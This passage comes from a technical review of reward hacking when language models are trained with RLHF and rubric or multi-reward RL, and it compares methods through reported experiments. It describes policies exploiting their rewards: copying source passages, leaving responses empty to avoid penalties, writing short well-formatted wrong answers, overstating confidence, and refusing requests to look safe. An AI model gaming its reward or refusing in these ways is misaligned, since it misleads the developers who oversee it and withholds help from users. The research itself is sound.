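The joint model was trained on more human judgments than the plain one, and on more detailed ones. None of the alternatives was given the same number of extra ratings of overall quality, so the experiment can't show whether the additional criteria made the difference or whether any extra ratings would have. The joint model was also more accurate overall. When it was trained on 40,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback and the ratings from HelpSteer2, its preference score reached 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for a plain gemma-2B model. Gao and colleagues found that better proxies over-optimize less even when every label is a binary choice.

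When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with reward models based on Mistral-7B, a stronger base model, the plain preference model no longer showed clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts. The joint model still achieved a higher gold reward. Both base models are small by current standards, and it is hard to tell from two sizes how much of this advantage would remain in a much larger reward model.

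The gold reward is also limited because it came from another model trained on overall preferences. If the judges behind those preferences overlooked confident factual errors, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did, the gold model could learn not to penalize them, and its score could rise even as accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Experiments of this kind can show that a policy exploited the difference between two reward models, but not that it exploited a fault the models share.

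Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare responses to 500 prompts. The policy trained on the joint model's preference score beat the one trained on a plain preference model 75.7% of the time with the smaller training set and 71.3% with the larger one. However, they told GPT-4o to consider the level of detail and didn't control for length.

They offer two theorems to explain the results. In the first, $r_S$ is the preference score and $r_M$ is the average of the predicted attribute scores, and for every response

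$$r_M(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon.$$

The constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on the data and the backbone. The proof assumes that the backbone's vectors have limited length and vary in every direction, that both outputs have their best possible weights, and that attribute ratings taken together tend to rise with the preference score. The last assumption is plausible for most preference data, but it concerns the total across attributes, so it can hold even if correctness falls while verbosity rises.

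The inequality may also guarantee very little. If the average attribute score is zero, $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the theorem ensures an above-average attribute score only for responses with a preference score above 4. The attribute scores are also the model's predictions, which may be wrong for unusual responses. The proof treats the backbone as fixed, so the same inequality, with different constants, would hold if someone trained a plain preference model first and fitted the attribute outputs afterwards. The inequality helps explain why adding the attribute scores to the reward made little difference, but not why joint training resisted hacking better than ordinary training.

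The second theorem does cover joint training. Roughly, it shows that attribute ratings add information about the parameters both outputs share, which makes the estimates of those parameters less noisy. But extra ratings of overall quality would also add such information, so the theorem doesn't show whether the number of criteria matters.

Joint training also improved the attribute scores. With Mistral-7B as the base model and 40,000 preference pairs, the average of these scores achieved 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 for a model trained on the attributes alone. Preference labels are cheap and plentiful, so a developer with only a few thousand detailed ratings could use such labels to strengthen a multi-criteria model.

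### Criteria inside ordinary reward models

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that predicts ratings on many criteria before combining them. The researchers started with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze its backbone, and trained a new output layer to predict 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets. A second, smaller network uses the prompt to assign a weight to each rating, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. The final reward is the weighted sum of the ratings.

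Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. To keep this correlation out of the reward, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple that removed the correlation on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. Since the backbone stayed frozen, its vectors must already have contained information about quality that the original single score didn't use. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy on ArmoRM's rewards, so the improvement shows that it ranks responses better, but not necessarily that it resists exploitation better. ArmoRM also learned how to weight its criteria from ordinary preference labels, so a bias in those labels could return.

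Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such information more systematically in *Probing Preference Representations*. Their benchmark, MRMBench, trains a simple classifier on an existing reward model's internal vectors to predict how people rated a response. It covers harmlessness and the same five attributes as HelpSteer2. The easy version has two categories for each criterion, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

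In the main comparison, the highest average was 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models do capture human preferences but that none ranks high on every criterion. The best model overall led on harmlessness with 90.9% but scored 69.9% on coherence, below a smaller model's 72.7%. With about 1,000 test examples per criterion, gaps of two or three points could be partly chance. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on the easy complexity test, probably because their classifiers gave the most common answer every time. Harmlessness scores differed much more between models, from 54.5% to 90.9%.

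Huo and colleagues then trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a policy with PPO. For every criterion, the correlation between a reward model's score on the hard version of MRMBench and the resulting policy's performance was above 0.8. MRMBench is therefore a useful predictor of policy performance. But the reward models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and more data probably improved many things at once, so the correlation doesn't show that capturing separate criteria caused the better policies.

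In a further experiment, Huo and colleagues used the criteria to decide when to distrust a reward. For each criterion, they grouped the reward model's internal vectors by rating and found the center of each group. During PPO, they discarded any response whose vector was far from all of these centers, reasoning that the reward model was then relying on something unfamiliar. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, against 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. They trained only one policy with each method, but the results suggest that criteria can help even when they don't contribute to the reward.

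### Removing one bias at a time

ODIN takes a different approach from the joint model. It uses no new human judgments, only the original preference labels and a count of the tokens in each response. The reward model has a quality output and a length output, and their sum must predict which response people chose. An additional loss,

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

pushes the correlation $\rho$ between the quality score $r_Q$ and the length $L$ toward zero, and the correlation between the length score $r_L$ and the length toward one. Developers then discard the length output before training the policy. This removes a feature known to mislead the reward model, but adds no information about what makes an answer good. In the coffee-machine example, it might stop the reward model from favoring Answer B for being longer, but it wouldn't reveal the wrong dose.

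Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal response lengths and found that those trained with ODIN had higher win rates than those trained with ordinary PPO, even when PPO was extensively tuned and included explicit length penalties. However, they measured hacking by length, the one bias ODIN was designed to remove.

Later tests were less favorable. Besides Zhang and colleagues' results, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy based on Gemma2-2B with PPO in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They found that ODIN's proxy reward kept rising while the policy's win rate fell. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so some caution is warranted, but they reached the same conclusion with different data and judges.

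Fu and colleagues had more success with a change that adds no criteria. They kept an ordinary reward model and replaced its score $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Raising the lead over the reference response from 0 to 3 then adds 0.45 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.045. The extreme scores at which hacking usually appeared therefore add little reward. This method had the highest win rate at the end of training, although they expect any policy to start hacking if training continues long enough.

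Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. As they strengthened the penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy ended training where they had started. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change with or without the penalty.

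Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence, because the two are linked in the reward model. The penalty may also have caused the damage more directly, by discouraging hedges and intermediate reasoning, which take up tokens. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have considered the correction a success.

They proved that this problem affects every evaluation based on a fixed set of responses, including RewardBench. Even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response, no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers true quality, because the outcome also depends on the starting policy. Under a KL penalty, the same scoring error can leave a rare exploit rare but make a common one dominant, even though the reward model's benchmark score is the same in both cases.

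A published method for correcting length bias shows how such a check can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and found that, with all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But optimization selects among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

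As a remedy, they propose training a policy or selecting responses with the corrected reward model, then measuring true quality along with several features that the correction didn't target, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 bias-correction studies they surveyed reported all of this. Even a complete set of these measurements can rule out only the biases measured. Zhang and colleagues tracked five attributes and a gold reward when they tested the joint model, but not expressed confidence or sycophancy, so their test doesn't show whether the policy had begun to exploit one of those instead.

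## Training on finer labels: controlled comparisons

The most direct test of finer supervision is to train two policies from the same starting model, one on coarse judgments and one on finer ones, and compare their responses. Such experiments seldom change only one thing. Finer supervision can carry more information about each response, identify which part of the response earned the reward (better "credit assignment"), or add criteria that the coarse signal left out. An experiment that changes all of these at once can show that a method works, but not which change was responsible.

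### Three kinds of error at three sizes of text

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison that many later studies build on. Their policy answered ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. For the finer labels, annotators read one answer per question and marked three kinds of error, using a different-sized span of text for each kind.

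| Kind of error | Unit of text |
|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence |
| Missing information | Whole answer |

They chose these units because annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence or part of a sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and combined them in PPO. The reward for token $a_t$, written after the text $s_t$, is

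$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th unit for criterion $k$, $R_k$ is the score of that unit and $w_k$ is the weight of the criterion. A false sentence therefore lowers the reward where that sentence ends. An ordinary reward model delivers its one score at the end of the answer.

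For the coarse labels, the same group of workers compared four answers to each question in pairs, taking every error into account but recording only which answer was better. Both kinds of label took about six minutes per question to collect. The table shows the trained policies' results on test questions, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
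| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Trained on preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Trained on three kinds of error | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

The relevance and factuality figures are the share of text units that the reward models classified as error-free, and the completeness figure is an average score. Preference training improved factuality and completeness but reduced relevance. These scores favor the finer method because its policy was trained against the same three reward models that produced them. But human annotators who checked 200 test answers also found more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence after preference training than before. They judged the finer policy's answers more complete than the preference-trained policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

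Their verdicts on overall quality were much closer. They preferred the finer policy's answer in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other policy's in 24.5% (49), with ties in the remaining 45%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly three times in ten. The finer policy made fewer errors of the kinds it had trained on, but the experiment doesn't show which policy people would rather use.

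The coarse policy's reward model was also poor, agreeing with human preferences on only 57.2% of pairs, whereas the completeness model was right on 70.9% of its comparisons. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall comparisons of long answers are ambiguous, which would be a drawback of coarse labels. More preference data or a stronger base model might still have narrowed the gap. The main comparison also changed both the text unit and the number of criteria, so we can't tell from it which change mattered more.

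The three rewards were still added together, so the result also depended on their weights. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length from 110 to 75 and raised the relevance score from 0.43 to 0.64. Factuality fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and completeness from 0.24 to −0.23.

### Removing one reward at a time

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with one of the three reward models removed. These are the results on their development questions.

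| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. This nearly tripled the completeness score, and the remaining rewards did not discourage it, but a standard measure of overlap with human-written answers fell from 44.3 to 38.5. Without the factuality reward, the policy tended to answer without using the passages and often made things up.

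In all three cases the omitted criterion ended below its level under the full reward, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts. This is good evidence that leaving out a criterion makes reward hacking more likely. It isn't evidence against adding scores together, because the full reward also added them and its answers stayed at about their original length. Dividing the text finely didn't prevent reward hacking, since the policy that copied passages was still receiving a factuality reward for every sentence.

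### Rewarding parts of a response

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues comes much closer to isolating credit assignment. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue web text without becoming toxic. The only criterion was the toxicity score $P$ from Perspective, a widely used classifier. The coarse reward was $1 - P(y)$ at the end of the text. The finer reward, given after each sentence $y_j$, was the change that the sentence made:

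$$P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

These changes sum to the last score minus the first, so the total differs from the coarse reward only by a constant (ignoring any discounting of later rewards). The two policies were therefore trained with the same criterion, the same classifier and in effect the same total reward. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. That score averaged 0.192 for the starting model, 0.130 with the coarse reward and 0.081 with the finer one. The finer reward also reduced fluency less. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the result shows that the finer reward made optimization more efficient, but not that it gave the model a better understanding of toxicity.

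Binary labels can also yield rewards for individual tokens. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, by Zhou, Ji and colleagues, trained a reward model to turn the rejected response in each pair into the preferred one, and to reproduce the preferred one unchanged. During PPO, each of the policy's tokens received +1 until the first mismatch with the reward model's version of the response. After that, tokens the reward model wouldn't have generated received −1 and the others received 0. Zhou and colleagues tested this reward both token by token and as a single sum at the end of the response. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The first two columns come from training on safety preferences and the last from a separate experiment on summarizing dialogues.

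| Reward | Helpfulness score | Safety win rate over starting model | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.65 | – | 147 |
| Ordinary reward model | −12.23 | 60% | 164 |
| Rewriting model, one sum | −8.22 | 64% | 144 |
| Rewriting model, per token | −4.03 | 81% | 145 |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy became somewhat safer, mainly by refusing to answer. Per-token rewards avoided most of the resulting loss of helpfulness. The two rewriting versions had the same reward model and the same total reward, so they probably differed because of better credit assignment. Summaries stopped growing longer in both versions, so the change in how the reward model was trained must have fixed that problem. Neither improvement required new human judgments. However, the evaluators were GPT-4 and a helpfulness reward model, and the policies were small.

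Zhou and colleagues also found a new way for a policy to exploit a fine-grained reward. When they kept the penalties but removed the positive scores, the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote nothing 86% of the time, because an empty response incurs no penalties.

For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected new judgments. Annotators read two long responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and chose the better response. This took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone, presumably because most of the time goes into reading. The same Llama model then revised each response one disliked passage at a time. The researchers paired each revision with the version before it and labeled the revision as preferred.

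The optimizer still received binary labels, but each pair now differed by one small edit. Four human judges compared the resulting policies on 40 prompts. The table shows their choices as Elo ratings, where a policy with a 169-point lead is preferred about 73% of the time.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1383 |
| Two sampled responses, human choice | 277 | 1465 |
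| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive edits | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the best method and ordinary preferences runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be tiny. Having more pairs made little difference. Pairs of complete responses (the original and its final rewrite) did almost as well as small edits.

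The gain may therefore come mostly from the rewritten text, which incorporates several human criticisms at once. An ordinary preference label only ranks two responses that the model has already produced, even if both are poor. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test having the model revise its responses without human highlights, so it's unclear how much the highlights contributed.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *2D-DPO*, tried to separate the effect of the size of the text unit from the effect of the number of criteria. They had GPT-4o score every sentence of each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. In their version of DPO, a weighted sum of these scores determines how strongly each sentence affects the update. A simpler version uses only the helpfulness score. The win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which a GPT-4 model judges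 the responses, were as follows.

| Training | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 29.4% | 25.9% |
| Sentence scores, one criterion | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| Sentence scores, five criteria | 30.3% | 27.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so no single step from ordinary DPO to the full method is convincing alone. The three methods ranked in the same order on two other benchmarks, which suggests a small real benefit. The gain was larger for a Llama model that had not yet had preference training (6.9% against 3.7% for ordinary DPO), but Li and colleagues give no one-criterion result for that model. GPT-4o's scores also added information that ordinary DPO didn't have.

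### Rubrics and checklists

Rubrics allow many more criteria, which can differ for every prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using GRPO with GPT-4o mini as the judge. One of their experiments comes close to independently varying whether the judge used a rubric or gave an overall rating from 1 to 10, and whether a reference answer was available. In the rubric condition, the language model used the reference answer, when available, to help write the criteria. The scores are for 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

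| | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric for each prompt | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points when the judge had no reference answer, but adding a reference answer to a plain overall rating gained almost as much (7.8 points). Both gains seem to have come from giving the judge information about what a good answer to that particular question contains, which either a rubric or a reference answer can provide. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, for every prompt. This did worse than prompt-specific rubrics, so naming several criteria isn't enough by itself.

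For the rubric scores in the table, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single rating from 1 to 10. In the main experiments, this did better overall than checking each criterion separately and adding up the points. The optimizer received one number per response with or without a rubric, so the gains from rubrics are evidence against the view that the single number is the main problem. HealthBench grades responses against rubrics written by physicians, which probably favors policies trained with rubrics. But the best rubric method also beat direct ratings on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms.

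*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with even coarser final labels. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored two responses to an instruction on every item of a checklist written for that instruction, sometimes using a small program that could check the item exactly. The researchers averaged the scores, labeled the higher-scoring response preferred and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. For comparison, they used the same judge with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist.

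On InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements a response meets, the starting model scored 78.1. Training on the judge's overall scores lowered this to 76.1, and training on checklist scores raised it to 84.1. Both methods used binary labels, but the checklist based them on better information. The checklist method also kept only pairs that differed strongly on at least one item, which may account for some of the gain. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, an ordinary reward model called Skywork produced a much better policy than the checklist method did.

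Early on, some policies trained to satisfy the checklists hacked the reward by writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself. To counter this, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, without excess material and in a suitable tone.

### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

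Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, studied such failures systematically in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong language model to check responses against the rubric criteria. A panel of three frontier models then judged the same responses against the same rubrics, so any disagreement between the training judge and the panel must come from how they applied the rubrics.

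At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted responses that met only part of a compound criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or were only roughly on the right topic.

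A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge with its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

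The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, but about 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% to errors or excesses it should avoid. In the coffee-machine example, Answer B would earn full credit for stating a dose of descaler unless the rubric also required the dose to be right. The trained policy's answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Much the same happened when Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward.

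The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also didn't train one on overall ratings, so the study can't show whether rubrics are easier or harder to exploit than those ratings. It does show that a long list of criteria can still leave out important ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They generate responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less likely those responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. In all four main training runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores and was smallest within 100 training steps of their peak. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off or begun to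 fall.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice. Its evaluation detects hacking by tracking whether the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores grows over time, because a constant bias in either judge would change the size of the gap but would not make it grow. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) proposes revising them during training based on what the policy writes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge, which lets them identify when a policy starts exploiting each one.

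### Several scores from ordinary preferences

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, kept the binary labels but changed how training used them. They used the same preference data to train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and a vector model that can represent preference cycles. The vector model compared responses along three learned dimensions. The researchers did not specify what these dimensions should mean, but they suggest that the dimensions roughly separate contrasts such as helpfulness versus verbosity and accuracy versus fluency.

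For each response $i$ in a group, they calculated how well it did against the others on dimension $l$, written $\hat s_l^{(i)}$, and put every dimension on the same scale before adding:

$$\hat A^{(i)} = \sum_{l=1}^{3} \lambda_l\,\frac{\hat s_l^{(i)} - \mu_l}{\sigma_l}.$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that dimension, and the weights $\lambda_l$ were equal in the main runs. They also added a controller that tracks each dimension's share of the variation between responses. If one dimension's share grows too far beyond its initial level, the controller reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

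An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after adjustment for length, against 41.9% with GRPO and the Bradley–Terry model. Its responses were also shorter. GPT-4 Turbo judged the comparisons, and there was no human evaluation. With only one dimension, the new method scored 44.2%. The controller never acts in that case, because the single dimension always accounts for 100% of the variation. Three dimensions without the controller scored 52.8%, so of the 12.3 points gained by going from one dimension to three, 8.6 come from the extra dimensions and 3.7 from the controller.

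The result also depended on how the optimizer combined the three dimensions. With the same labels and reward model, normalizing them together instead of separately lowered the score to 52.3% and raised average length from 1,600 to 2,104.

Using three dimensions didn't prevent over-optimization in longer training. Without the controller, the win rate peaked at 55.9% after two passes through the prompts and fell to 47.8% after five, compared with 56.5% after five passes with the controller. The controller acts only when its measure of drift exceeds 0.2, so it is unclear why the two runs had already diverged after three passes. The run without it was 3.7 points behind by then, but its drift was only 0.11. Drift may have spiked earlier, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

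Umer and colleagues prove that their method gives a lower advantage to a response that exploits one dimension, provided its weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its gain on that one. They compare this with a scalar reward that already scores the exploit higher. But a scalar reward that added the same normalized scores would also reject the exploit, and their optimizer itself uses one number per response in the end. The proof therefore supports keeping information about several dimensions until the scores are on a common scale, but it doesn't show that every scalar reward must fail.

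### Adding confidence to right-or-wrong grading

A finer scale for overall quality doesn't guarantee a good reward. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, the ten-point overall rating without a reference answer was the weakest of the reinforcement-learning rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead kept the two-valued label and refined the reward. Their policy gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

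$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A policy that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

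Some measures of forecast accuracy lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues proved that a bounded penalty avoids this problem if it is suitably scaled.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from sets of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information. They measured the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

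| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Confidence gap, trained task | Confidence gap, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made the policy's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar tasks than before training. Adding the Brier term more than halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on those tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy on the trained task. Damani and colleagues also took the policy trained with the right-or-wrong reward and, without changing it, trained a second model to predict when its answers were correct. This model used only the same kind of label, yet it reduced the gap to 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on the others. The binary labels already contained most of the information needed for calibration,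 but the right-or-wrong reward did not train the policy to use it.

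## Adding separate scores together: experiments on aggregation

Developers who score several criteria separately usually add the scores before training a policy on them. A weighted sum can never select certain balanced responses, and in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, increasing the weight on relevance made responses less factual. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 go further and claim that adding scores can cause reward hacking even when every score is valid. Most of the rewards in these papers are automatic rules that check whether an answer is correct, follows a format or stays under a length limit. Such rules leave little doubt about what each score measures, so the failure is easy to see. Extending the results to human judgments of accuracy, tone or safety is an inference.

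### Accuracy, format and length in one sum

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. Each response earned three rewards between 0 and 1:

- accuracy, which was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer;
- format, which was 1 if the response consisted of a marked reasoning block followed by a marked answer block;
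- length, which was 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and then fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

When rewards for correctness, formatting and brevity are added with equal weights, a response that is only correct, [1,0,0], scores 1, the same as one that is only well formatted, [0,1,0]. A short, well-formatted wrong answer, [0,1,1], scores 2.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length rewards rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. Responses became much shorter, and most were well formatted but wrong. Yuan and colleagues argue that training cannot easily recover from this state, because few groups of responses still contain a correct one for GRPO to reinforce.

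They compared the fixed sum with their own method, which adjusts the weights during training. The table gives average percentage scores on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

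The policy trained with fixed, equal weights is less accurate than the adaptive policy but has a higher average over the three criteria, which is the objective it was trained on. This complicates the researchers' explanation that the fixed sum traps the policy in an inferior solution. A policy that was always correct, brief and well formatted would have scored higher, but none of their methods found one. The adaptive policy would score higher than the fixed-weight one only if accuracy counted more than 2.1 times as much as each of the other criteria. The failure therefore lies at least partly in the choice of equal weights when accuracy mattered most.

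The format and length rewards also overlapped. A response that reaches the 3,000-token limit usually fails on both, so the sum in effect counted finishing before the limit twice. This overlap is probably why the two scores are almost identical after training.

The adaptive method multiplies three quantities for each reward $i$: $S_i$ is larger when the reward's average lags behind the others, $V_i$ when it fluctuates more, and $P_i$ when it has stopped improving. With $K$ rewards, the weight is

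$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_{j} S_j V_j P_j}, \qquad S_i = \log\!\big(1 + e^{5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\big),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the recent average of reward $i$ and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages. Suppose accuracy averages 0.3, format and length average 0.9, and the other two quantities are equal for all three. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.32 and the others 0.34 each, so a response that is only correct earns 2.32 and a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.68.

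By default, the formula doesn't account for how important each reward is. It helped here because the most important reward was also the one that lagged, but it would have shifted weight to format if format had lagged. The headline accuracy of 60.7% is the best of twelve settings, the lowest of which reached 54.5%, and most of the results come from single training runs, so the improvement over the starting model is uncertain. The improvement over the fixed sum is much less uncertain, since every setting beat it by at least 17 points.

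A fixed sum doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which initially solved only 8.5% of the problems, the same equal weights raised accuracy to 15.9%, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%. A model that solves few problems has little accuracy to lose, and learning to finish its answers on time may have helped. The algorithm also mattered. With PPO and the same sum, Qwen3-4B-Instruct kept an accuracy of 54.3%, but its format and length scores reached only 53.5% and 55.8%, so PPO may have optimized the sum less thoroughly.

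Yuan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models to answer questions with citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, the fixed sum raised the citation score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. On ASQA, another question set, both scores rose. In one of their examples, the user asked for a name, and the response cited a document containing it but described a government department without giving the name.

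### How the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, worked out a simple model of this failure. There are two rewards, each 0 or 1: a primary one, such as correctness, and a secondary one, such as brevity. The policy can take an easy approach, a hard approach or one that earns nothing. The easy approach always earns the secondary reward and earns the primary one with probability $\eta$. The hard approach earns both with probability $\eta$, and otherwise earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$. The expected sums are

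$$E_{\text{easy}} = 1 + \eta, \qquad E_{\text{hard}} = 2\eta + (1-\eta)\rho,$$

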